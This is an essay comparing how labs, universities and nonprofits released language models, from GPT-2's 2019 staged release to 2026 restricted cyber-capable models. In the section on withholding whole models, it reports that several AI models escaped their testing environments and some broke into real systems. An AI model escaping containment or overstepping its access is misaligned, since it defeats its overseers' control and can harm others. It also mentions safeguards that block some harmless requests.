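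A language model learns to predict the next word in a text and can then write by predicting one word after another. Its size is its number of parameters, the values it adjusts during training. The largest models in this comparison had between 1.5 and 8.3 billion parameters and are weak by today's standards. By 2024, anyone could train the smallest version of OpenAI's model in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). These release decisions are therefore evidence about how organizations behave when they suspect a danger, but almost none about present risk.

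### How OpenAI released GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage for several paragraphs. On familiar topics like Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the laboratory feared the model could be used for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper and a version with about 8 percent of the parameters. Before the announcement, it showed drafts to outsiders, including the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Ryan Calo. It called its release decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision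 was right.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 from the paper. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, it held back the product and much of the data but released the idea. Holding these back would stop people who could download a model but couldn't train one.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

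| Version (parameters) | Released in 2019 | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 14 | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| 355 million | May | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 774 million | August | 50% | A report on misuse, a template for sharing agreements |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 | 100% | A stronger detector, an updated report |

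OpenAI also gave four outside groups early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output.

Partners received a copy of the model under a legal agreement, access through a secure interface, or both. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, summarizes the agreement. A partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. In 1981 a panel drawn largely from American universities had rejected compulsory NSA review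 of cryptography papers, but by 2019 a university could face compulsory review by a private laboratory as a condition of studying its model. OpenAI had this power because it owned the model, much as Xerox could stop Merkle's paper because it owned the work.

### What OpenAI found, and whether it mattered

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two versions made it more inclined to release the full model.

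The Middlebury group fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that the models could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI's best detector recognized the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but in August OpenAI had said that a working system would probably need 99.9 percent or more. On a website with a million human posts a day, a detector that was wrong about 5 percent of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 posts a day, compared with 1,000 if it were wrong about 0.1 percent.

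OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but nobody writing code to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

The lack of visible misuse is weak evidence for the final release, because only the smaller versions were public for most of the nine months. OpenAI released the largest version despite mostly discouraging findings on credibility, propaganda and detection. In August, it had released a model twice the size of the previous one in the same post where it said the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

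The spread of similar models probably mattered more. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that secrecy could no longer stop a motivated person, since OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. By November other groups had published larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the release partly to give the field a complete test case. OpenAI therefore lifted the restriction when withholding the model no longer achieved much, but any competitive advantage had gone by then too, so the timing doesn't show whether the motive was caution or commercial secrecy.

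### A profit-making arm in March

On March 11, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI introduced OpenAI LP, a company in which investors and employees could earn a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the limit would belong to the original nonprofit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing. Most of its staff moved to the new company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) complained that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly".

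OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, when it was a nonprofit, but had released all of it by November, after becoming partly commercial in March. This is the opposite of what we would expect if seeking profit had made OpenAI more secretive. The new structure may have made OpenAI less careful, since the move to staged release came about two months after the change. But OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version in May because many others could already train a similar model.

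Little else had changed by then. Four of the seven people credited with the February announcement also worked on the May update. The nonprofit board was still in charge, and OpenAI said it was developing technology and not commercial products. A reorganization on this scale also takes time to prepare, so the people who withheld GPT-2 in February may already have been planning it. The episode shows that a new legal form had no obvious effect on one release over eight months. It is not a good test of what happens once investors expect returns and there is a product to sell. (The company became a public benefit corporation in 2025.)

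Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI was a for-profit or a nonprofit. MIT Technology Review called it a for-profit in August, while The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) still called it a nonprofit in November. Anyone sorting the year's models by type of organization would have had the same trouble.

### Grover, from a university and a nonprofit

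Researchers at the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built Grover to study machine-written fake news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover writes a matching article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported that people rated propaganda rewritten by Grover as more trustworthy than the human-written originals, by 2.42 to 2.19 on a three-point scale.

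"Defending Against Neural Fake News" found that the best detector of articles written by the language model Grover was Grover itself. A version of Grover distinguished the model's articles from human-written ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative. The paper concluded that withholding the generator would also withhold the best way to detect its articles.

OpenAI's later work weakened this argument. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyze text rather than write it, and beat a detector of equal size built on GPT-2. OpenAI had also published 250,000 text samples from each version of GPT-2, so other researchers could have trained a detector on them without the full model.

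Zellers and colleagues also released their models in stages. They published the code and the smaller models first, but gave the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied. In July, Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that more than 30 research teams had received it. Zellers thought the arrangement far from ideal because checking each applicant took time and the team had made up the rules on its own. On September 17 the team let anyone download the largest model. It explained in GitHub's *Grover* that several months had passed and other large models were now public, so full release would do little harm.

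Grover was less purely academic than its listed affiliations suggest, since its funders included the National Science Foundation, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, Samsung, Google and Facebook.

### Salesforce, NVIDIA and other companies

In September 2019 the business-software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters. Users could add a code to make it write in a particular style, such as that of a horror story or a product review. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) wrote in *CTRL* that they published every trained version for the sake of openness and replicability. Each version was slightly larger than the model OpenAI was still withholding.

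Salesforce withheld nothing, but its procedure was cautious. Before the release, its researchers tried to foresee malicious uses and had experts at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organizations, review their plans. They attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to e-mail them about how they were using the model. They preferred outside review to self-restraint by researchers, which they thought had a poor historical record. Keskar and colleagues don't name any change that the reviewers asked for.

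OpenAI was working with the Partnership on AI at the same time, on norms for publishing AI research, so the same adviser was involved with both organizations while one staged its release and the other published in full.

According to OpenAI, by August 2019 NVIDIA, whose chips many developers use to train AI, had trained a much larger model than GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes how NVIDIA's researchers split an 8.3-billion-parameter model across 512 chips. The abstract is about engineering and gives neither access terms nor any reason for restricting access. In September, Keskar and colleagues called CTRL the largest publicly released language model, which implies that NVIDIA's was not available to download. If so, the largest of these models stayed private without any stated concern about harm, and it would be a mistake to count that as caution.

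Smaller companies followed OpenAI more closely. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Hugging Face, which makes language software, decided not to release some of its internal models. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and noted that the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover were the same size.

### Two student copies

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no research funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 building a copy of GPT-2, with free computing from a Google program for researchers. He had already released two smaller versions, one of them slightly larger than the largest version of GPT-2 OpenAI had published by then. He planned to release the full-size copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

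After talking to researchers, Leahy changed his mind about releasing his copy. Holding it back offered very little protection, because he had already found that it performed significantly worse than the original, as he reported in *Addendum*. Still, his decision shows that someone with no employer or contract, and with a strong wish to publish, could be persuaded to wait.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their copy of GPT-2 in August, soon after OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version. Their copy had 1.5 billion parameters and scored about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students who were new to language modeling could do this, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They also agreed with the Grover team that such models help detect machine-written text.

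The students adapted Grover's published code with few changes. Grover's team was still vetting applicants for its largest model, but its partial release helped the students put an equally large model online without any vetting. Google supplied the students with computing that they valued at about $50,000.

Because OpenAI kept its dataset private, Brown graduate students built a public replacement from web pages linked on Reddit. By 2023 people were downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

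Communication was poor on both sides. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they had mostly been unable to learn how other people's replications were going.

### Who held back what

| Model and developer | Largest size | Date of largest model | Access to the largest model | Stated reason |
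|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Announced February | Selected partners, then everyone from November 5 | Fear of misuse, then little evidence of it |
| Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | Described in May | Researchers who applied, then everyone from September 17 | Defence needs the model, and later others were public |
| Copy of GPT-2, Leahy | 1.5 billion | June | None | Persuaded by other researchers |
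| Copy of GPT-2, Brown students | 1.5 billion | August | Everyone at once | Easy to copy, useful for detection |
| CTRL, Salesforce | 1.63 billion | September | Everyone at once, with a non-binding code of conduct | Openness and replicability |
| Megatron-LM, NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Trained by August, paper in September | Apparently none | None in the abstract |

Release decisions varied as much within each kind of organization as between kinds. Among the students, Leahy withheld his model, while the pair at Brown published theirs. Among companies, Salesforce released everything, while AI21 Labs released only a smaller version. A university team had the policy closest to OpenAI's, and it also vetted researchers before releasing its largest model to everyone.

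Funding doesn't explain the pattern well either. Google provided computing or technical help for Grover, CTRL and both student copies, yet the four models had four different release policies. Federal funding in the life sciences came with rules, but Google evidently set no common rule about release.

Timing explains more than the kind of organization does. OpenAI was the first to announce a model of this size. Four developers eventually released one to everyone, and OpenAI was the last. Each group that finished later had less to gain by waiting. The Grover team gave this as a reason for ending its restrictions, and it may also have made Salesforce's decision easier. OpenAI delayed full release for nine months, but a comparable model was public after about six, when the Brown students published theirs. The unilateralist's curse makes this outcome likely when many groups can build the same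 thing.

### Was it a stunt or useful practice?

MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some people saw OpenAI's decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. There was reason for suspicion, since announcing a powerful model and then withholding it attracts attention, and OpenAI began presenting its new structure to investors less than a month after the announcement. But OpenAI named specific harms, shared the model with people who studied them, and spoke with companies that disinformation campaigns might target. A publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of this work. OpenAI could have wanted both the attention and the safeguards.

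Critics also thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, though the phrase "too dangerous to release" came from press coverage, not its announcement. The day after that announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The Brown students' figure six months later was almost the same. Zellers argued that a serious propagandist could afford to train something bigger, and that existing models needed too much human help to do significant damage. By November, even Solaiman and colleagues thought less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had first believed.

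The complaint that academics could not properly check OpenAI's work has held up best. Zellers objected that in February OpenAI had demonstrated the full model to journalists but given researchers working on defences only a weaker one. Gokaslan and Cohen could not tell whether they had filtered their data as OpenAI had, because OpenAI never published its criteria. Partners with access had to submit their papers for approval, so nobody could test the full model independently until OpenAI released it or someone rebuilt it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that researchers would not fear losing it after reporting unflattering results.

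OpenAI mainly defended its handling of GPT-2 as practice for stronger models, on the view that it was better to make mistakes with a weak model than with a dangerous one. It had predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published, and in February 2019 it said the field would eventually need rules for such cases. The Gradient's *Perspectives* page lists an appeal by Hugh Zhang, dated February 19, for OpenAI to release the model, and an article by Eric Zelikman two weeks later arguing against release, so the decision at least started the debate OpenAI wanted.

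Staged release became a recommended method, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), but it works only while the developer keeps control of the model. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered it online. Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who helped make the GPT-2 decision at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, compared that decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024).

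## AI models released by companies, nonprofits and public institutions

In 2019 a university, a nonprofit and a pair of students could each train a language model about as large as OpenAI's, but developers like these can no longer match the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, lists 95 notable models from 2025, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. Companies produced 87 of them, partnerships between companies and universities five, academia one, and other developers two.

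Stronger models are usually more dangerous to release. If companies restrict their models more often than universities do, it may be because the companies' models are stronger. A university that publishes a small model in full may have judged the risk correctly.

Stanford HAI counts release method and type of developer separately, so its published figures don't show which method each developer used. In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. The next most common method was to publish open weights without restrictions on use. Only eight models came from outside industry, so companies must have released at least 37 of the 45 API models.

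| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Released through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 37 to 45 (43 to 52 percent) |
| Everyone else | 8 | 0 to 8 |

About half of the companies' models therefore came out some other way, and the figures provide almost no evidence about other organizations. Epoch AI's larger database has 3,731 models and a field for the type of organization, so someone could work out the exact split. But with eight models on one side, a precise answer for 2025 would still be weak evidence. It is more informative to compare decisions inside one company, and then to compare organizations that built similar models.

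### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, gave about 150 organizations a preview of Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released one model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and, working with the US government, Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

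Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two models with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable about certain risky topics, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos. It set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking, so they catch some harmless requests, but said they would affect fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The November versions keep the two-model split, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos.

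This looks more like caution than commercial secrecy. The stated danger is specific, and the first people to receive the model included some who could fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic also charged the same price for both versions, so it wasn't limiting access to the stronger one to charge more for it. But only an organization that keeps its model on its own servers can offer two versions this way.

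A head start for defenders works only if they finish their repairs before attackers get an equivalent model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a race. Suppose attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year, defenders finish their repairs at a rate of *μ* per year, and everyone gets the model after *τ* years. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance that a defender wins the race is:

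*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey uses 0.95 as an illustrative rate for skilled attackers, which means they take about a year on average to find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average (*μ* = 4), a two-month head start gives them a 45 percent chance of finishing first, and a six-month head start gives them 74 percent. Even an unlimited head start gives them only 81 percent, because some attackers find a substitute quickly. Two months separated the Mythos preview from Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards should extend the defenders' advantage for as long as the safeguards hold.

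Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. An updated release before the company's stock market listing cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85 percent, and cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60 percent for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Customers had complained about refusals. The danger had not fallen, so this does not look like the planned end of a temporary restriction. But better filters can also block fewer harmless requests while still stopping harmful ones, so these figures alone don't show whether the filters improved or Anthropic accepted more risk.

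Anthropic did not make every decision about these models. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that government directives had earlier led to the models' withdrawal. Someone who knew only that the models were unavailable for a time could wrongly attribute this to the company's caution.

### Holding back whole models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three further restrictions, which some news reports conflated. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It had also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and might wait longer.

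Only the pause on general release clearly fits the definition of release caution, since it withholds finished models because of possible misuse. When training is postponed, there is nothing to release yet. Restricting employees has no parallel in the other cases. Bell Labs and the flu laboratories didn't have to worry that a result might act on its own. But CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that several companies' models escaped their testing environments over the summer, and some broke into real systems. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, access like that of its employees.

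The restrictions came soon after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, following an offering that raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently were not deterred by a delay that cost the company sales, though one day's trading doesn't show why they bought. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, which is harder to explain as publicity.

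Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Other critics thought the company had sped up the whole industry by using AI to build better AI. Their complaint is more about how fast Anthropic develops models than how it releases them. A company can be careful about each release and still shorten the time before a less careful rival has something similar.

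Axios reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and said it would at first give only trusted testers the most powerful of those abilities. The company also warned customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Some customers would probably have paid for the hacking abilities, so limiting them is good evidence of caution about public harm.

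### Companies that give their weights away

Some companies publish the weights of large models, and nobody can recall those weights once they are out. Meta did so with its Llama models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba (with its Qwen models) and DeepSeek have done the same under permissive licences. Google keeps its Gemini models on its own servers but publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma. OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

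Companies release models openly largely for commercial reasons. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explaining that more users would help to improve Llama. It also describes a leaked memo in which Google employees warned that the company had "no moat" against open models and should try to lead the ecosystem around them. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness", in which a company gives away an expensive model to shape a market that it hopes to profit from in another way.

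Profit can therefore favor either secrecy or openness. Commey writes the payoff to a private laboratory as:

*U* = *π* − *χJ*

A laboratory's release policy can depend on both its profit and how much of the total harm it bears itself, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it few sales. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same models. Even if both companies bore the same share of the harm, they could make opposite decisions about releasing weights.

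Releasing a model openly affects safety because users can remove its safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the most cautious model refused nearly all dangerous biology questions in tests, while the least cautious refused fewer than 10 percent. The most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Some models that refused few questions were old or small, so refusal rates don't directly measure danger. SecureBio reports that a few closed models have the strongest protections, but it also works inside Anthropic as an evaluator.

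Still, a company can be cautious and publish weights. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay in releasing its open models to allow more safety tests, noting that weights can't be taken back once they are published. The company later released those models but kept its strongest ones on its own servers. Google likewise publishes the weights of Gemma but not Gemini. At both companies, a model's strength seems to influence the decision to publish its weights more than any general attitude to openness.

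### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

The directors of an ordinary US company mainly serve its shareholders. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. In Commey's terms, this legal form could raise *χ*, the share of the harm that the company takes into account. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance them.

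OpenAI has had three legal forms, so its history allows a before-and-after comparison. In October 2025 it removed the limit on investors' returns that it had set in 2019 and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

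| OpenAI's form | Model | How OpenAI released it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, until March 2019 | GPT-2 | Small version only |
| Limited-profit company, 2019 to October 2025 | GPT-2 | Full weights in stages, by November 2019 |
| | GPT-3 (2020) | API |
| | GPT-4 (2023) | Hosted, with few technical details |
| | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Open weights |
| Public benefit corporation, since October 2025 | Astra (2026) | Hosted, with the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers |

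OpenAI's release decisions do not closely follow its legal form. As a limited-profit company, it published the full GPT-2, kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 on its servers, and then published gpt-oss less than three months before its conversion to a public benefit corporation. When it released the full weights of GPT-2 and gpt-oss, competitors had already published comparable models. The limits on Astra came after the conversion, but by then OpenAI's models could do much more harm. OpenAI might have been just as cautious in 2026 if it had kept its 2019 legal form.

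Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much the same things about their models. A shared legal form can't explain the similarity, because the researchers finished scoring before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. Shared origins might explain it, and so might selling similar products to similar customers.

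The two companies also moved in opposite directions in the same week, when OpenAI restricted Astra and Anthropic advertised that its updated models would interrupt customers less often. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. With only two companies of this corporate form at the frontier, and one of them recently converted to it, we can't tell whether the form makes a company more cautious, but these decisions do show that it leaves a lot of room for choice.

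### Open models from a nonprofit and from public institutions

Nonprofits and public institutions still build general language models, mostly smaller ones. The Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that helped build Grover, makes the OLMo family and publishes the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers release this much. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 and released it as open source for only four.

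In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with its weights, data and methods. Unlike the Grover team in 2019, they did not treat openness as a risk to manage in stages. The Allen Institute, which worked on Grover, has become more open since then, though its legal form has not changed.

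Organizations that exist to let others inspect and reproduce AI probably release their models mainly because the models add little to what people can already download. Withholding them would also defeat the organization's purpose. That second reason comes from the organization's mission rather than its tax status, since OpenAI was a nonprofit when it first withheld the full GPT-2 model.

Stanford HAI reports that the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4, a company model nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks. Few nonprofits and universities have so far had a general model strong enough to show how cautiously they would release it. As small models improve, these organizations will have to make harder decisions about releasing them.

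Other open projects are hard to assign to one kind of organization. The BigScience project, which released the language model BLOOM in 2022, had more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organizations. Hugging Face, a company, coordinated it, and the French government subsidized the computing. BigScience published the weights under a licence that prohibited specific harmful uses. Like Salesforce's code of conduct for CTRL, the licence depended on users' cooperation, because the project could not switch off downloaded copies.

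### AI models for biology

Biological AI models allow a better comparison because universities build most of the publicly documented ones and companies build some of the best known. These models can design proteins, predict how a virus will behave or write new DNA sequences. Most have harmless uses, but a few could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard, such as filters on harmful answers, limits on access or the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data. Only 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment before release.

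The list includes the leading general-purpose language models because they can answer questions about biology. Of these, 95 percent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 percent of the other models. Epoch AI gives only percentages, but they are consistent with 21 of 22 language models and 17 of 1,174 others.

This is mostly a difference between products, though it can look like one between companies and universities because companies build nearly all the leading language models and universities build most of the others. A chatbot with millions of users can explain a dangerous procedure to anyone who asks, while a program that predicts whether a drug molecule will bind to a protein needs an expert user and may have no plausible harmful use. Epoch AI doesn't break down safeguards by type of organization, and it has information about the organization for only 72 percent of the models.

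The type of model also limits which safeguards a developer can use. Among language models with safeguards, 95 percent filter requests or answers during use, and 62 percent restrict access. Only 6 percent of specialized models with safeguards filter during use. Unlike a company that hosts a chatbot, a university group that publishes code on a website has no place to install a filter.

Prominent models were more likely to have safeguards. Epoch AI classed 72 models as notable because of their developers, citations or place of publication, and 35 percent of those had safeguards. If the 72 include all 22 language models, about four of the other 50 (8 percent) had safeguards, compared with about 13 of the 1,124 less prominent models (1.2 percent). Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The numbers are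 small, but they suggest that developers of specialized models respond to capability or public attention too.

One pair of specialized models allows a nearly matched comparison between a nonprofit and a company. The nonprofit Arc Institute developed Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model, and the company EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a protein model. Both developers published weights for a version trained without certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. The Arc Institute also assessed Evo 2's risks and tested it for dangerous abilities before release.

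Removing training data limits what the model learns while still letting anyone download it, so the method works for an organization with no servers. But it also makes the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses. It stops casual users more reliably than skilled ones because, as Epoch AI warns, someone with the missing sequences could train the published model on them and recover the ability.

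Epoch AI published the list of models but removed the information about which ones have safeguards, which it shares only with people who have a legitimate reason to see it. A public list of powerful biological models without safeguards would be useful to people who want to misuse them.

### Who held back what

| Model | Developer | What stayed back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
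| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, public benefit corporation | A version with fewer safeguards, except for approved users | Since June 2026 | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| New frontier models | Anthropic | General release | Until misuse filters improve | Misuse |
| Astra | OpenAI, public benefit corporation | Strongest hacking abilities, except for trusted testers | No end date | Misuse in cyberattacks |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, limited-profit company | Nothing, after a delay | A few weeks in 2025 | More safety tests |
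| Llama | Meta, ordinary company | No weights | None | Building an ecosystem |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, nonprofit | Certain pathogen sequences in the training data | Permanently | Misuse in biology |
| ESM3, open version | EvolutionaryScale, company | Certain pathogen sequences in the training data | Permanently | Misuse in biology |
| OLMo | Allen Institute, nonprofit | Nothing | None | Open science |
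| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Nothing | None | Open science |

The developers made all these decisions themselves. Companies account for four of the five rows in which a developer held something back for more than a few weeks, but the three from Anthropic and OpenAI involve models far stronger than any that a nonprofit or public institution has built. Where a company and a nonprofit built similar biological models, they took the same precaution.

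### Why transparency is not caution

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few attempts to score AI developers on a common scale. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclosed. The items cover the data, labor and computing used to build a model, its abilities and risks, and what happens once people use it.

The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36. Part of the drop may be because Wan and colleagues revised the items and added new companies, but they also found that companies had stopped disclosing some information.

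A high score doesn't mean that a company is careful about what it releases. A developer could describe its training data fully and publish its weights with no safeguards, while another could reveal little but test its models thoroughly and refuse to sell the dangerous parts. Anthropic, which restricts its strongest model more than most developers do, scored in the middle. Open weights are also a poor guide to a company's score. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

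Some of the items relate to caution, such as whether a company reports its tests for dangerous abilities, but a combined score mixes these with items such as energy use. Even the test reports are often hard to check because companies give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

The index can't be used to compare kinds of organization either, because every developer it scored in 2025 was a company. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want documentation before they buy. Customers can therefore give companies a commercial reason to be open, although companies also have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret from rivals.

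### Does withholding serve competition?

Critics of closed models argue that companies can use safety as a respectable excuse for protecting their market. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for leaving out details of the model's size, data and training. Stanford HAI has since found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

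Caution can also be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to let rival companies know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei presents this as a way to get competitors to copy good practices, but it also means Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts staff. The rise in Anthropic's share price after the November announcement also suggests a commercial benefit.

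Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the details of the releases lend the claim some support. Competition alone would explain why Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Mythos, but not why it refuses hacking requests, which annoys paying customers, or turns away people who would pay to use the model. It could keep the weights from rivals and still sell every ability of the model through an API.

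Companies' motives therefore depend on what they withhold. Keeping a model's parameter count secret protects the company far more than it protects the public. Restrictions on using a model for hacking or biological weapons protect the public but cost the company some sales, even if its reputation helps it recover part of that loss.

Even sincere caution can fail because, Commey argues, withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one elsewhere. Under Commey's illustrative rates, 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of ordinary defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction, so immediate release would extend access to the other 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of those defenders. Casual criminals, who have almost no substitutes, would gain the most. Commey found that any of four policies, from strict control to nearly unrestricted open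 weights, could be best under some assumptions.

Restricting access to a model helps for longer when its developer has a larger lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. SecureBio estimates that the best closed models lead the best open-weight models by only about four months. If a company that profits from openness then publishes a comparable model, the closed model's safeguards will protect the public only from people who don't know about the open one.

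## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

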